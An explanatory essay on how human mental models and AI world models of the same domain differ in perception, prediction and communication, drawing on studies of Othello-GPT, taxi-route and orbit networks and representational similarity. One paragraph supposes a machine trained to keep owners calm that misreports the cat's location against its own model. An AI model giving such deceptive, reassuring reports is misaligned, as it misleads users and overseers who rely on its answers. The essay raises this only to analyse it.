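# Human and machine models of the same domain: how they differ in perception, prediction and communication

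## What it means for a person or a machine to model a domain

A model of a domain is an internal structure that specifies which states the domain can be in, how likely each state is, how one leads to the next, and what an observer would see in each. The domain is the part of reality a person or machine has to deal with, such as a road, a chessboard or a room. Psychologists call a person's model a mental model, while a machine's is called a world model in computer science. In current AI systems, the world model, if it exists at all, is usually somewhere in the activity of a neural network.

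A person and a machine that deal with the same domain therefore work from two models. For example, a cat's owner, who is at work, and a machine both use a camera on the living room wall to keep track of whether the cat is in the room. The camera covers the rug and most of the floor, but not the door or the space behind the sofa. The owner and the machine can disagree about the cat for quite different reasons.

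### Mental models

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) split reasoning into three steps. A person translates an outside event into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back, either by building something or by recognising that a prediction has come true. Craik thought that machines could go through the same steps. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that adds oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum follows the height of the tide. It counts as a model, though it looks nothing like the sea, because it has a "similar relation-structure" to the tide, by which Craik meant that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the moment.

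Testing a model is cheaper, faster and more convenient than testing the thing it represents. An engineer can imagine a train crossing a bridge to find out whether the bridge would hold, without building it. Craik hypothesized that the nervous system does this with patterns of excitation, so that an animal carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions and can try out alternatives before it moves. He admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty. He also pointed out that every model must break down somewhere, because it will have properties the original lacks or lack some that the original has. Two models of the same room may break down in different places.

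Forty years after Craik wrote about what a mind could do with a model, Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) described what people actually do with theirs. Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem on every machine, although only one of the three types needed clearing. One user, who had to clear the display halfway through a problem, was reluctant to do so for fear of erasing the stored numbers as well. From these observations, which were not a controlled experiment, Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people can "run" them only to a limited degree, and that people mix up similar devices and keep habits they themselves call superstitions. Pressing CLEAR more than necessary is still reasonable, because one rule that works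 on every calculator spares the user from remembering which calculator needs what.

Norman also distinguished a conceptual model of a device from a user's mental model of it. For a device t, a designer or teacher invents the conceptual model, C(t), which should be accurate, consistent and complete. The user develops the mental model, M(t), by using the device, and it only has to work. The camera's manual belongs to C(t), while the owner's false belief that the camera would catch the cat on its way out belongs to M(t). Similarly, an engineer's diagram of a neural network is not the model that the network contains.

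### World models

Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses what it describes as the prevailing definition: internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which states change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines the term as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from state to state, built with limited computing power. The team notes that some researchers value such a model mainly for understanding the present situation and others mainly for predicting the next one. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a video generator may produce lifelike footage of a room but lose track of a cat once it is out of sight.

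*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines when a network contains a world model, using the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the living room into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into motor commands in stages. Under this definition, the network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the robot's place on a floor plan from the network's activity at an intermediate stage. The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the floor plan by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. Good performance is not enough either. A lookup table could give every next position in tic-tac-toe without a mistake, but it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. The definition is deliberately modest, requiring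 only that the network represent the present state, not that it be able to simulate what follows.

Any representation of the floor plan in such a network comes from training. To train a language model, engineers have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compare its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust its numerical weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The error measures only the predictions and has no term for hidden states. But much text comes from a source with hidden states, and predicting that text well depends on estimating them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports a theoretical version of this point, that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, must represent the probabilities of all possible continuations to minimise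 the error.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether language models estimate hidden states. They gave six open-source language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, which are small random processes that jump between hidden states and emit a letter at each jump. The best possible predictor of such a string keeps a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. A linear readout from the language models' activity recovered this belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When the researchers overwrote that part of the activity with an unrelated belief, the predictions became much worse, so the models were using it. Thirty of the 40 processes were new designs and so unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Training on ordinary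 data had apparently left the language models able to estimate the hidden states of an unfamiliar process. These processes are much simpler than an everyday domain such as a living room.

### A notation for both models

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have a compact way of writing all this down. The person's model is W = (S, P, Ω, O), with four parts:

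- S is the set of states. Each state s is a whole course of events and not a snapshot. "The cat lies on the rug at noon and slips behind the sofa a minute later" is one state.
- P assigns a probability to every s. It covers how things start (cats are on rugs more often than on curtain rails) and also the dynamics, that is, how things go on from there (cats do not walk through walls).
- Ω is the set of possible observations, here every recording the camera could make. A single recording is ω.
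- O is a map from states to observations. O(s) is the recording that the camera would make if s happened.

The owner can use a recording to infer where the cat went. Suppose the camera takes one frame a minute, and the noon frame shows the cat on the rug but the next shows an empty rug. For a cat on the rug at noon, the owner's P gives a probability of 0.7 that it stays there for the next minute, 0.2 that it goes behind the sofa and 0.1 that it leaves the room. The second frame rules out staying. The other two possibilities fit the recording equally well, so their probabilities keep the same ratio and are rescaled to add up to one, giving 2/3 that the cat went behind the sofa and 1/3 that it left the room. The notation for the result is P(s | O(s) = ω), the probability of each state s given that it would have produced the recording ω.

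One more function turns beliefs into speech. Answer takes a question q in ordinary language, together with a probability distribution over S, and returns a reply. The owner's reply to "Is the cat in the room?" is then

Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

which in this case comes to something like "probably, it may be behind the sofa". The owner of the formula is idealised. Norman's calculator users did nothing so orderly, and no one needs to believe that a brain stores a table of states. The notation describes what a person would conclude who had these concepts and expectations and made no slips.

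The machine's model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Its observations are the same as the owner's because both watch the same camera, but everything else may differ. For example, S′ might contain no cats, only a few thousand small patches of surface, some of which are furry and tend to move together. This model may predict video well, but Answer cannot use it, because Answer works on the owner's states, and the word "cat" is defined in terms of those states.

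The missing piece is the correspondence c, a map from S′ to S. For each state of the machine's model, c returns the state of the person's model that describes the same situation. It might group the furry patches into one animal and put that animal on the rug. The reply one would want from the machine is then

Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The procedure is to infer what is going on in the machine's own terms, translate the result into the person's terms using c, and answer from that translation. When c is applied to a whole distribution, the probability of a person's state s is the sum of the probabilities of all the machine's states that c maps to s. There are usually many of these, so c loses detail, some of which may matter. c must also depend on the situation rather than the recording, because a live cat and a photograph of a cat held up to the lens can produce the same recording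 but are different states.

### Three gaps

With the symbols in place, it is possible to say where two models come apart.

A perception gap exists when O and O′ differ, or when the two sides receive different inputs. If the machine also has an infrared sensor, it can detect the warmth of a cat behind the sofa, and the owner cannot. The gap can also occur when both sides receive identical video. Suppose the cat casts a faint shadow on the wall, and the machine's O′ connects the shadow with a hidden cat but the owner's O does not. The owner then treats as noise the same pixels that the machine uses as evidence. *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2018) collected real cases from the technology of the time. Researchers had given voice assistants commands in ultrasound, which the devices picked up and people in the room could not hear. Many semi-autonomous cars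 concentrated on moving objects and ignored stationary ones, which led to serious crashes with obstacles such as stopped fire trucks. The driver could plainly see the truck and might reasonably have assumed that the car had detected it too, but that would be a mistake about the car's model, which is a separate matter.

In a simulation gap, the dynamics in P and P′ differ. Suppose the owner and the machine have the same two frames and the same O, but the machine has learned from months of recordings that this cat goes to the kitchen for its food at noon. Its P′ assigns 0.7 to staying on the rug, 0.05 to the sofa and 0.25 to the door. After the second frame, the machine assigns 1/6 to the sofa and 5/6 to the door, whereas the owner assigned 2/3 and 1/3. The owner therefore thinks the cat is probably in the room, while the machine's model implies that it has probably left.

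This disagreement is about the present, but it comes entirely from different expectations about what cats do next. A disagreement about what is in a scene is therefore weak evidence of a perception gap. Distinguishing a perception gap from a prediction gap requires holding perception fixed and checking whether the predictions still differ. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, using AI models that take in images and text. They selected the test cases in which the models had answered every relevant question about the current scene correctly, then checked the models' predictions of how objects would collide, slide or drop. If poor perception had been the only problem, accuracy should have been much higher on these cases. Across four models, it changed by between −1.1 and +4.0 percentage points. The models date from around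 2024, so the result is out of date as a measure of ability, but the method is still useful. It doesn't separate the gaps perfectly, because a model can answer the questions about a scene correctly and still misjudge a speed by enough to make its prediction wrong.

A communication gap is a fault in c. Suppose W′ is excellent and the machine has correctly placed the cat behind the sofa. If c is missing, the machine represents this only as a cluster of patches behind a low obstacle and cannot usefully answer the owner's question. It is worse if c is wrong, for example if it maps every warm, furry cluster to "cat" and there is a hot-water bottle in a fleece cover on the armchair. The machine may track the bottle flawlessly, predict how fast it cools, and never confuse it with the cat in its own model, but it will still report a cat. More footage or a better sensor would not help, since nothing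 is wrong with O′ or P′. The same fault can also make the machine misinterpret the owner's requests, such as a request for an alert "if the cat leaves", because it has to find the states in S′ that this phrase describes.

### What is not a gap between models

Neither W nor W′ contains any preferences. This follows the usual practice in AI. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* uses a standard description of an agent in its environment, which lists states, actions, observations, a rule for how states change, a rule for how states produce observations, and a separate reward function R. One can change R without changing the rest. The owner and a visitor with an allergy might have identical models of the room but want opposite things from the cat.

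The separation is harder in practice than the notation suggests. A machine could have a correct W′ and a good c, but have been rewarded in training for keeping owners calm. It might then report that the cat is in the room when its own model has the cat on the street. Improving c would change nothing, because the fault lies in what the machine is optimising. But the answers alone will often not distinguish this from a communication gap, since in both cases the machine has the right state inside and produces the wrong sentence.

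Plain ignorance is a separate case. If the owner was making coffee and missed the second frame, owner and machine may have the same model and differ only in which observations they have. Sending the owner the frame removes the difference. This is a fair test for telling ignorance from a perception gap, because replaying the video does not teach anyone what the faint shadow means. I think the distinction is blurry in some cases. For example, a false-colour infrared display turns a difference in sensors into a frame that one can send.

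Ignorance in this sense also differs from never having thought of a possibility. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), a survey of work by economists and logicians, calls the latter a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". An owner who has no idea that there is a cat flap behind the curtain is not unsure whether the cat used it. No state in S has the cat leaving that way, so P gives the event no probability, and the rescaling above cannot give it any, whatever a recording shows. If the machine's S′ includes such exits, c has nothing suitable in S to map them to, so the omission in the owner's model causes a communication gap.

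### Same predictions, different concepts

The definitions are hard to apply when two observers make the same predictions but divide the scene into different parts. Suppose the owner represents the scene as cats, sofas and doors, and the machine represents it as patches. Both have the same inputs and assign the same probability to every possible recording, so no recording would surprise one more than the other. It is unclear whether there is a simulation gap between them.

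We cannot tell whether the dynamics differ by comparing P and P′ directly, because P assigns probabilities over S and P′ over S′. We can compare their predictions for the camera, which agree, or, if c exists, use it to translate states before comparing them. A claim that the dynamics differ is therefore about either predicted observations or translated states. In the first sense, these two observers have no simulation gap. They may still have a communication gap, which even perfect video prediction would not reveal.

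Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this difficulty to the philosopher Quine, who popularised the point that models with the same testable predictions can have radically different insides. They ask when translation between such models is still guaranteed. Suppose the room has a second camera, and the owner and the machine agree on the probabilities of everything the two cameras record. Each explains the recordings with their own hidden variables, called latents. Wentworth and Lorell require that these latents account for everything the two recordings have in common, so that the recordings are independent once the latents are fixed. If one of the owner's concepts can be read off either recording alone, any latents the machine uses must then determine it. For example, when both cameras have a clear view of the rug, the machine's latents must determine whether the cat is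 on it.

The proof for the exact case starts by fixing the machine's latents, which makes the two recordings independent. The verdicts read from them, "on the rug" or "not on the rug", are then independent too. But the two verdicts always agree, and independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so the machine's latents must already determine the verdict. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee. The machine could use the first camera's recording itself as its latent, and the owner's concept would then have to be readable from that recording alone. The same applies to the second camera. Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that tolerates small errors, which would be necessary for real cameras.

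For concepts like this one, then, part of c is certain to exist, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is simple or easy to find. Wentworth and Lorell also think that shared concepts are common in practice. They argue that infants must already have most of the candidate meanings for a new word, because they learn it from a handful of examples. But the theorem covers only what shows up redundantly in the observations, so it does not cover a cat behind the sofa, out of view of both cameras, which is the case the owner would most want to ask the machine about.

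## Whether trained machines have models of their domains

All three gaps can be defined only if the machine has a model of the domain, W′, to compare with the person's. A network trained to predict the next camera frame might have learned thousands of separate shortcuts, such as "after a tail at the left edge, expect an empty rug". Like the lookup table for tic-tac-toe, it could predict well without a model, so low error on the training task doesn't show that it has one. Most researchers have looked for better evidence in board games, street maps and simulated planets, because they know the true state at every step in these domains.

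### Finding a board inside a network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games. Its input was a list of moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols. It never received a board, the rules, or any hint that the symbols were squares on a grid. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data all games with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game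 tree.

The researchers looked for the board using probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activity at one layer and outputs some property, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. Training the probe does not change the network. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network but about 26% on the untrained copy. The comparison with the untrained copy matters because even a random network preserves some information about the moves, and a flexible probe might have computed the board from that alone.

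*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Whether the disc is black is an exclusive or of this label and whose turn it is, which no linear function can compute. With the labels changed to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The network had represented the board linearly all along, but researchers had looked for it in their own terms, black and white. A correspondence c from this network's board to a person's therefore has to take into account whose turn it is.

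The result holds across several architectures. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them had learned the board layout and represented it with very similar features.

### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe establishes only a correlation. The camera network's activity might encode the brightness of the rug without any later computation using it. To find out whether Othello-GPT used its board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a position, adjusted the activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, let the network finish its computation, and compared its top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000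 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on unreachable boards are more convincing, since the network could not have stored the right answers from its training games. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activity at every layer.

In language models, information can be readable from the internal activity without having a clear causal effect on the answer. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this at eight points in the training of Pythia, a family of open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using controlled questions with a designated answer. By step 1,000, a linear probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every size of model, but the largest model's own answer scores carried hardly any information about the right answer. Xun then added the probe's direction to the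 activity and measured how far the correct answer's score rose, compared with adding random directions of equal length. There was no clear difference in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, adding the probe's direction made the answer worse. Only one combination showed an improvement, which had disappeared by the next checkpoint. The lag between the variable becoming readable and having a causal effect did not close in larger models. A smaller replication on OLMo-2, another open family, gave weaker evidence of the same pattern.

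This is good evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from it, but weaker evidence that these models didn't use the information. Xun pushed gently at a single site, whereas Li and colleagues had edited five layers in a row because later layers would otherwise draw on unedited copies. For the two largest Pythia models, the measurement noise was also larger than any effect in the study. Xun's null result is compatible with that of Balcells and colleagues, whose language models' predictions got much worse when a whole belief state was overwritten.

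### A board computed by a bundle of rules

Even when a network uses its internal model of the board, it may compute that model in a way that is nothing like a person's. A person would start from the previous position, place the new disc and flip the discs it traps. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because a transformer would need about one layer per move, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

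Researchers who later examined the network's internals found many local rules instead. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, and it is sometimes wrong, so later layers have to correct it. The researchers thought a collection of such heuristics was the best explanation, though they could not rule out a more compact algorithm running alongside them. The network may also have more than one way of choosing moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game it often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board, perhaps because most of the few remaining empty squares are legal anyway. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage.

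Othello-GPT's predictions depend on an internal representation of the board, which it appears to compute with a bundle of heuristics. "A world model or a bundle of heuristics" is therefore partly a false choice. The reliance on heuristics still matters, because this representation may be wrong in positions that too few of them cover.

### Different routes to the same state

Probes compare a network with the truth one state at a time, so they do not establish that the network handles the connections between states consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents tests of this consistency that require only the network's outputs. The tests apply to domains that are deterministic finite automata. These have finitely many states, and in each state a token, such as a move or a turn, is either illegal or leads to exactly one next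 state.

A network can pass the obvious test, producing a legal next token, without any model of its domain. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two different boards may also allow the same moves for a long time before a column fills up in one and not in the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two distinct states of an automaton without redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long, so a test has to cover more than the next token.

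Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q. Let L′(s) be the set that the network accepts after a sequence s, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above a small threshold. Take two sequences s₁ and s₂ that lead to the states q₁ and q₂. The boundary B contains the minimal continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, where "minimal" means that everything up to the last token is legal from both. B′ is the boundary that the network implies, computed in the same way from L′(s₁) and L′(s₂). Then

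precision = |B′ ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B′|

recall = |B ∩ (L′(s₁) \ L′(s₂))| / |B|

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes. The random program above has a recall of 0. Vafa and colleagues use the scores in two tests. In the distinction test, q₁ and q₂ are different states. In the compression test, s₁ and s₂ are different routes to the same state, so there is nothing to distinguish. The pair scores 1 if B′ is empty and 0 otherwise.

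They applied the tests to directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. The last column gives the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced each proposed turn, with 10% probability, by a random legal one.

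| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Perturbed shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes scored very well on the older measures. For pairs of places it had not seen together, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting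 map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not fully explain the network's false map.

The low recall score is weaker evidence than the low compression score that the network lacks a model of the streets. A network trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and this lowers its recall score. The low compression score is harder to attribute to the training data, because the shortest way on from a street corner does not depend on how the taxi got there. The compression test is strict, however, since one mismatched continuation is enough to fail a pair of routes.

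The training data made a large difference. The network trained on random walks, which visit parts of the map that sensible drivers avoid, coped with far more detours. Likewise, in Othello, the network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. Changing the training objective has helped less so far. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the shortest routes and had them predict up to eight tokens ahead, which raised compression precision only from 0.108 to 0.114. Adding terms to the objective that tied the long-range predictions to the network's own later activity raised it to 0.143.

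### Learning a new task from a few examples

A model of a domain should also help answer questions it wasn't built for. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, while Newton's laws also give the force on it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize from its examples in some ways rather than others.

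The test starts from a candidate world model, given as a state map φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. The researchers create many small datasets D in which the label of an input depends only on its state, with the labels themselves chosen at random. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further on those examples, and call the resulting prediction function m_D. Then they compare its predictions for pairs of other inputs, Xᵢ and Xⱼ:

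R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(Xᵢ) = m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ) ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs. R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states.

The example uses four recordings of the living room. The cat is in the room in x₁ (by day) and x₂ (by night), and out of it in x₃ (by day) and x₄ (by night). The state map φ records only whether the cat is in the room. Each dataset contains only x₁ and x₄. It labels "in" as a and "out" as b, with a and b each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. For simplicity, the scores below cover all four recordings.

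| Learner | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises by cat | a | a | b | b | 1 | 1/2 |
| Generalises by light | a | b | a | b | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that goes by cat and the one that goes by light both fit the two examples perfectly and differ only in how they extend them. The one that goes by light gives the two recordings with the cat in the room the same label only when a equals b, which happens half the time. The same is true of the two with the cat out, so its R-IB is 1/2. Among the four pairs with different states, x₁ and x₃ always agree, as do x₂ and x₄, and the other two pairs agree half the time. The average is 3/4, so D-IB is 1/4. A learner that always outputs 0 has a perfect R-IB, so the test needs both scores. Even the right model gets a D-IB of 1/2 here, because a and b are equal half the time,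 and Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that perfect performance is 1.

One of their domains was a row of five positions along which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put. A transformer trained on sequences of moves always predicted a legal one, yet scored 0.483 for R-IB and 0.677 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older recurrent type of network, scored much higher, at 0.782 and 0.921. In Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, and its scores were 0.703 and 0.624. The same architecture without any Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning the game had not made the transformer generalise more by board position.

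The networks seem to have generalised by something coarser than the exact board. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the result was often wrong, but its legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. The transformer's D-IB was also lower for different boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than for boards with different legal moves (0.625). It tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves as alike, and its training had required it to know only those moves. Pre-training still helped with the new task of saying which player had more discs. The pre-trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% without pre-training.

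### What the orbit network had learned

For the best-known result of the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so the researchers fine-tuned the network on simple functions of these, but it generalised poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. A simple nearest-neighbour method that received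 the true state recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the data were sufficient to recover the law.

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. When they repeated the experiment, the deeper layers lost information about quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and came to rely on constants such as mass. This fits the original results rather well, since three of the five nonsense formulas contain a mass but no distance. When Internò and colleagues left the network frozen, they could recover the inverse-square law from a linear readout. Across their physics experiments, such readouts reached correlations above 0.90 with the true quantities on systems outside the training range, while with fine-tuning the correlation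 could fall to about 0.05. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network has learned. In a supernova simulation, it gave high accuracy although the original network had failed to learn the dynamics.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own symbol, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the published network had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points in its input layer. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added for stability. Networks given a long history fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. Networks given only the most recent positions developed internal representations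 of the force.

The replies partly conflict. Liu and colleagues think that the original network could hardly have represented the force without a good map of space, whereas Internò and colleagues could read the force out. Both may be right, because later layers could build a good map even if the one in the input layer is poor. But the readout shows only that the information is present. Vafa and colleagues were testing whether the network uses that information when it learns something new, and a network could fail that test even if the force could be read out perfectly with its weights frozen.

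The ellipse-fitting networks raise a different problem, because an ellipse and a position on it adequately describe a planet's state without Newton's variables. The discrete-state test, which uses R-IB and D-IB, does not penalise this description, since it depends only on which inputs share a state. The orbit test used linear functions of Newton's variables, and these functions are not linear in the variables of an ellipse. The test would therefore have been harder for a network with a Keplerian model than for one with a Newtonian model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires choosing a world model in advance. A low score is evidence that the network lacks that model, but the network may have another.

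### Large language models and people

Findings from small networks trained only on moves or coordinates may not apply to frontier models, which have been trained on physics textbooks and can reason before they answer. There is little direct evidence about frontier models. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a fully specified answer. But when two different sets of statements left the same seatings open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which statements could be added, with a compression precision of 0.21. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

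The 2025 paper tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the orbits of five planets. The prompts gave the force at 10 of 450 time steps, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other steps were poor, and none of the models' predictions followed Newton's law. The test was small and omitted the fine-tuning that the full method requires. In the paper's sample prompt, the planet's distance from the sun changes by only about 5%, so the ten values would fit many laws. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026. The results show that a model that can state Newton's law may not apply it to unlabelled numbers, but they don't show how often this happens now.

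Another objection is that people use piecemeal rules too. Norman's calculator users had no coherent model of the calculator, and someone who knows two routes to the same shop may never have noticed where they cross. None of the network studies ran its tests on people. They compare networks with the true automaton or the true law, a standard that most human mental models would also fail. The scores therefore measure how far a network falls short of the truth, but not whether a person would do better.

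### Having a model by degrees

Whether a machine "has a world model" therefore depends on which states matter, over what part of the domain, and for what purpose. Othello-GPT represents the board in the sense that a linear readout can recover the board state from the network's activations, and the network's moves depend on that representation. This can be true even if a similar network does not generalise according to board state when it learns a new task. A probe recovers the taxi's location from the Manhattan network about nine times out of ten, but different routes to the same corner do not always lead to the same continuations.

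Coarseness is the dimension most likely to cause trouble between a person and a machine. Training pushes a network to separate states that lead to different predictions, but the push is weak when the states differ only much later. Suppose the cat is either asleep behind the sofa or has left through the door. Either way, the camera will record an empty room for the next few hours, so a network trained to predict the next frame gives up almost no accuracy by merging the two states, even though the owner wants to tell them apart. By the logic of Myhill and Nerode they are still different states, because in one of them the cat will eventually come out from behind the sofa.

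## How the likeness of two models is measured

The studies of Othello, taxi routes and orbits compared a network with the true state of its domain. Comparing a network with a person is harder because their parts do not correspond. A brain scan consists of voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many cells, and no voxel is the counterpart of a unit in a network. Nobody can match even two networks of the same design unit by unit. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that training twice on the same data with the same algorithm gives two different vectors, or lists of numbers, for "cat", because training starts from random values. The position of the vector for "cat" relative to all the others stays the same.

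Researchers therefore compare how each model relates objects to one another, instead of comparing individual units. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, define representational alignment as how far the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They describe an early method from 1970, in which the psychologists Shepard and Chipman compared two sets of relations among the same objects. Two systems can represent a cat in completely different ways and still match on these relations, for example if both represent it as more like a dog than a lamp.

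### Comparing two tables

The standard method today is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, used it to compare networks with human brain scans, recordings from macaque brains and people's judgements of similarity. The two systems being compared receive the same items. For each pair of items, the researchers calculate a dissimilarity within each system, which is one minus the correlation between its patterns of response to the two items. These values form a table for each system, and the score is the rank correlation between the two tables.

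Suppose the living room contains a cat, a dog, a fur cushion and a lamp, and the owner's table is

| Owner | Dog | Cushion | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Dog | | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Cushion | | | 0.50 |

while the machine's table is

| Machine | Dog | Cushion | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Dog | | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Cushion | | | 0.60 |

From most to least alike, the owner's order is cat–dog, cushion–lamp, cat–cushion, dog–cushion, cat–lamp, dog–lamp. In the machine's order, these same pairs have the ranks 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 and 6. The differences d between the two ranks are 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 10. With n = 6 pairs, the rank correlation is

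ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 ≈ 0.71.

Only the order counts, so it does not matter that the two tables use different scales or that one system has more units than the other.

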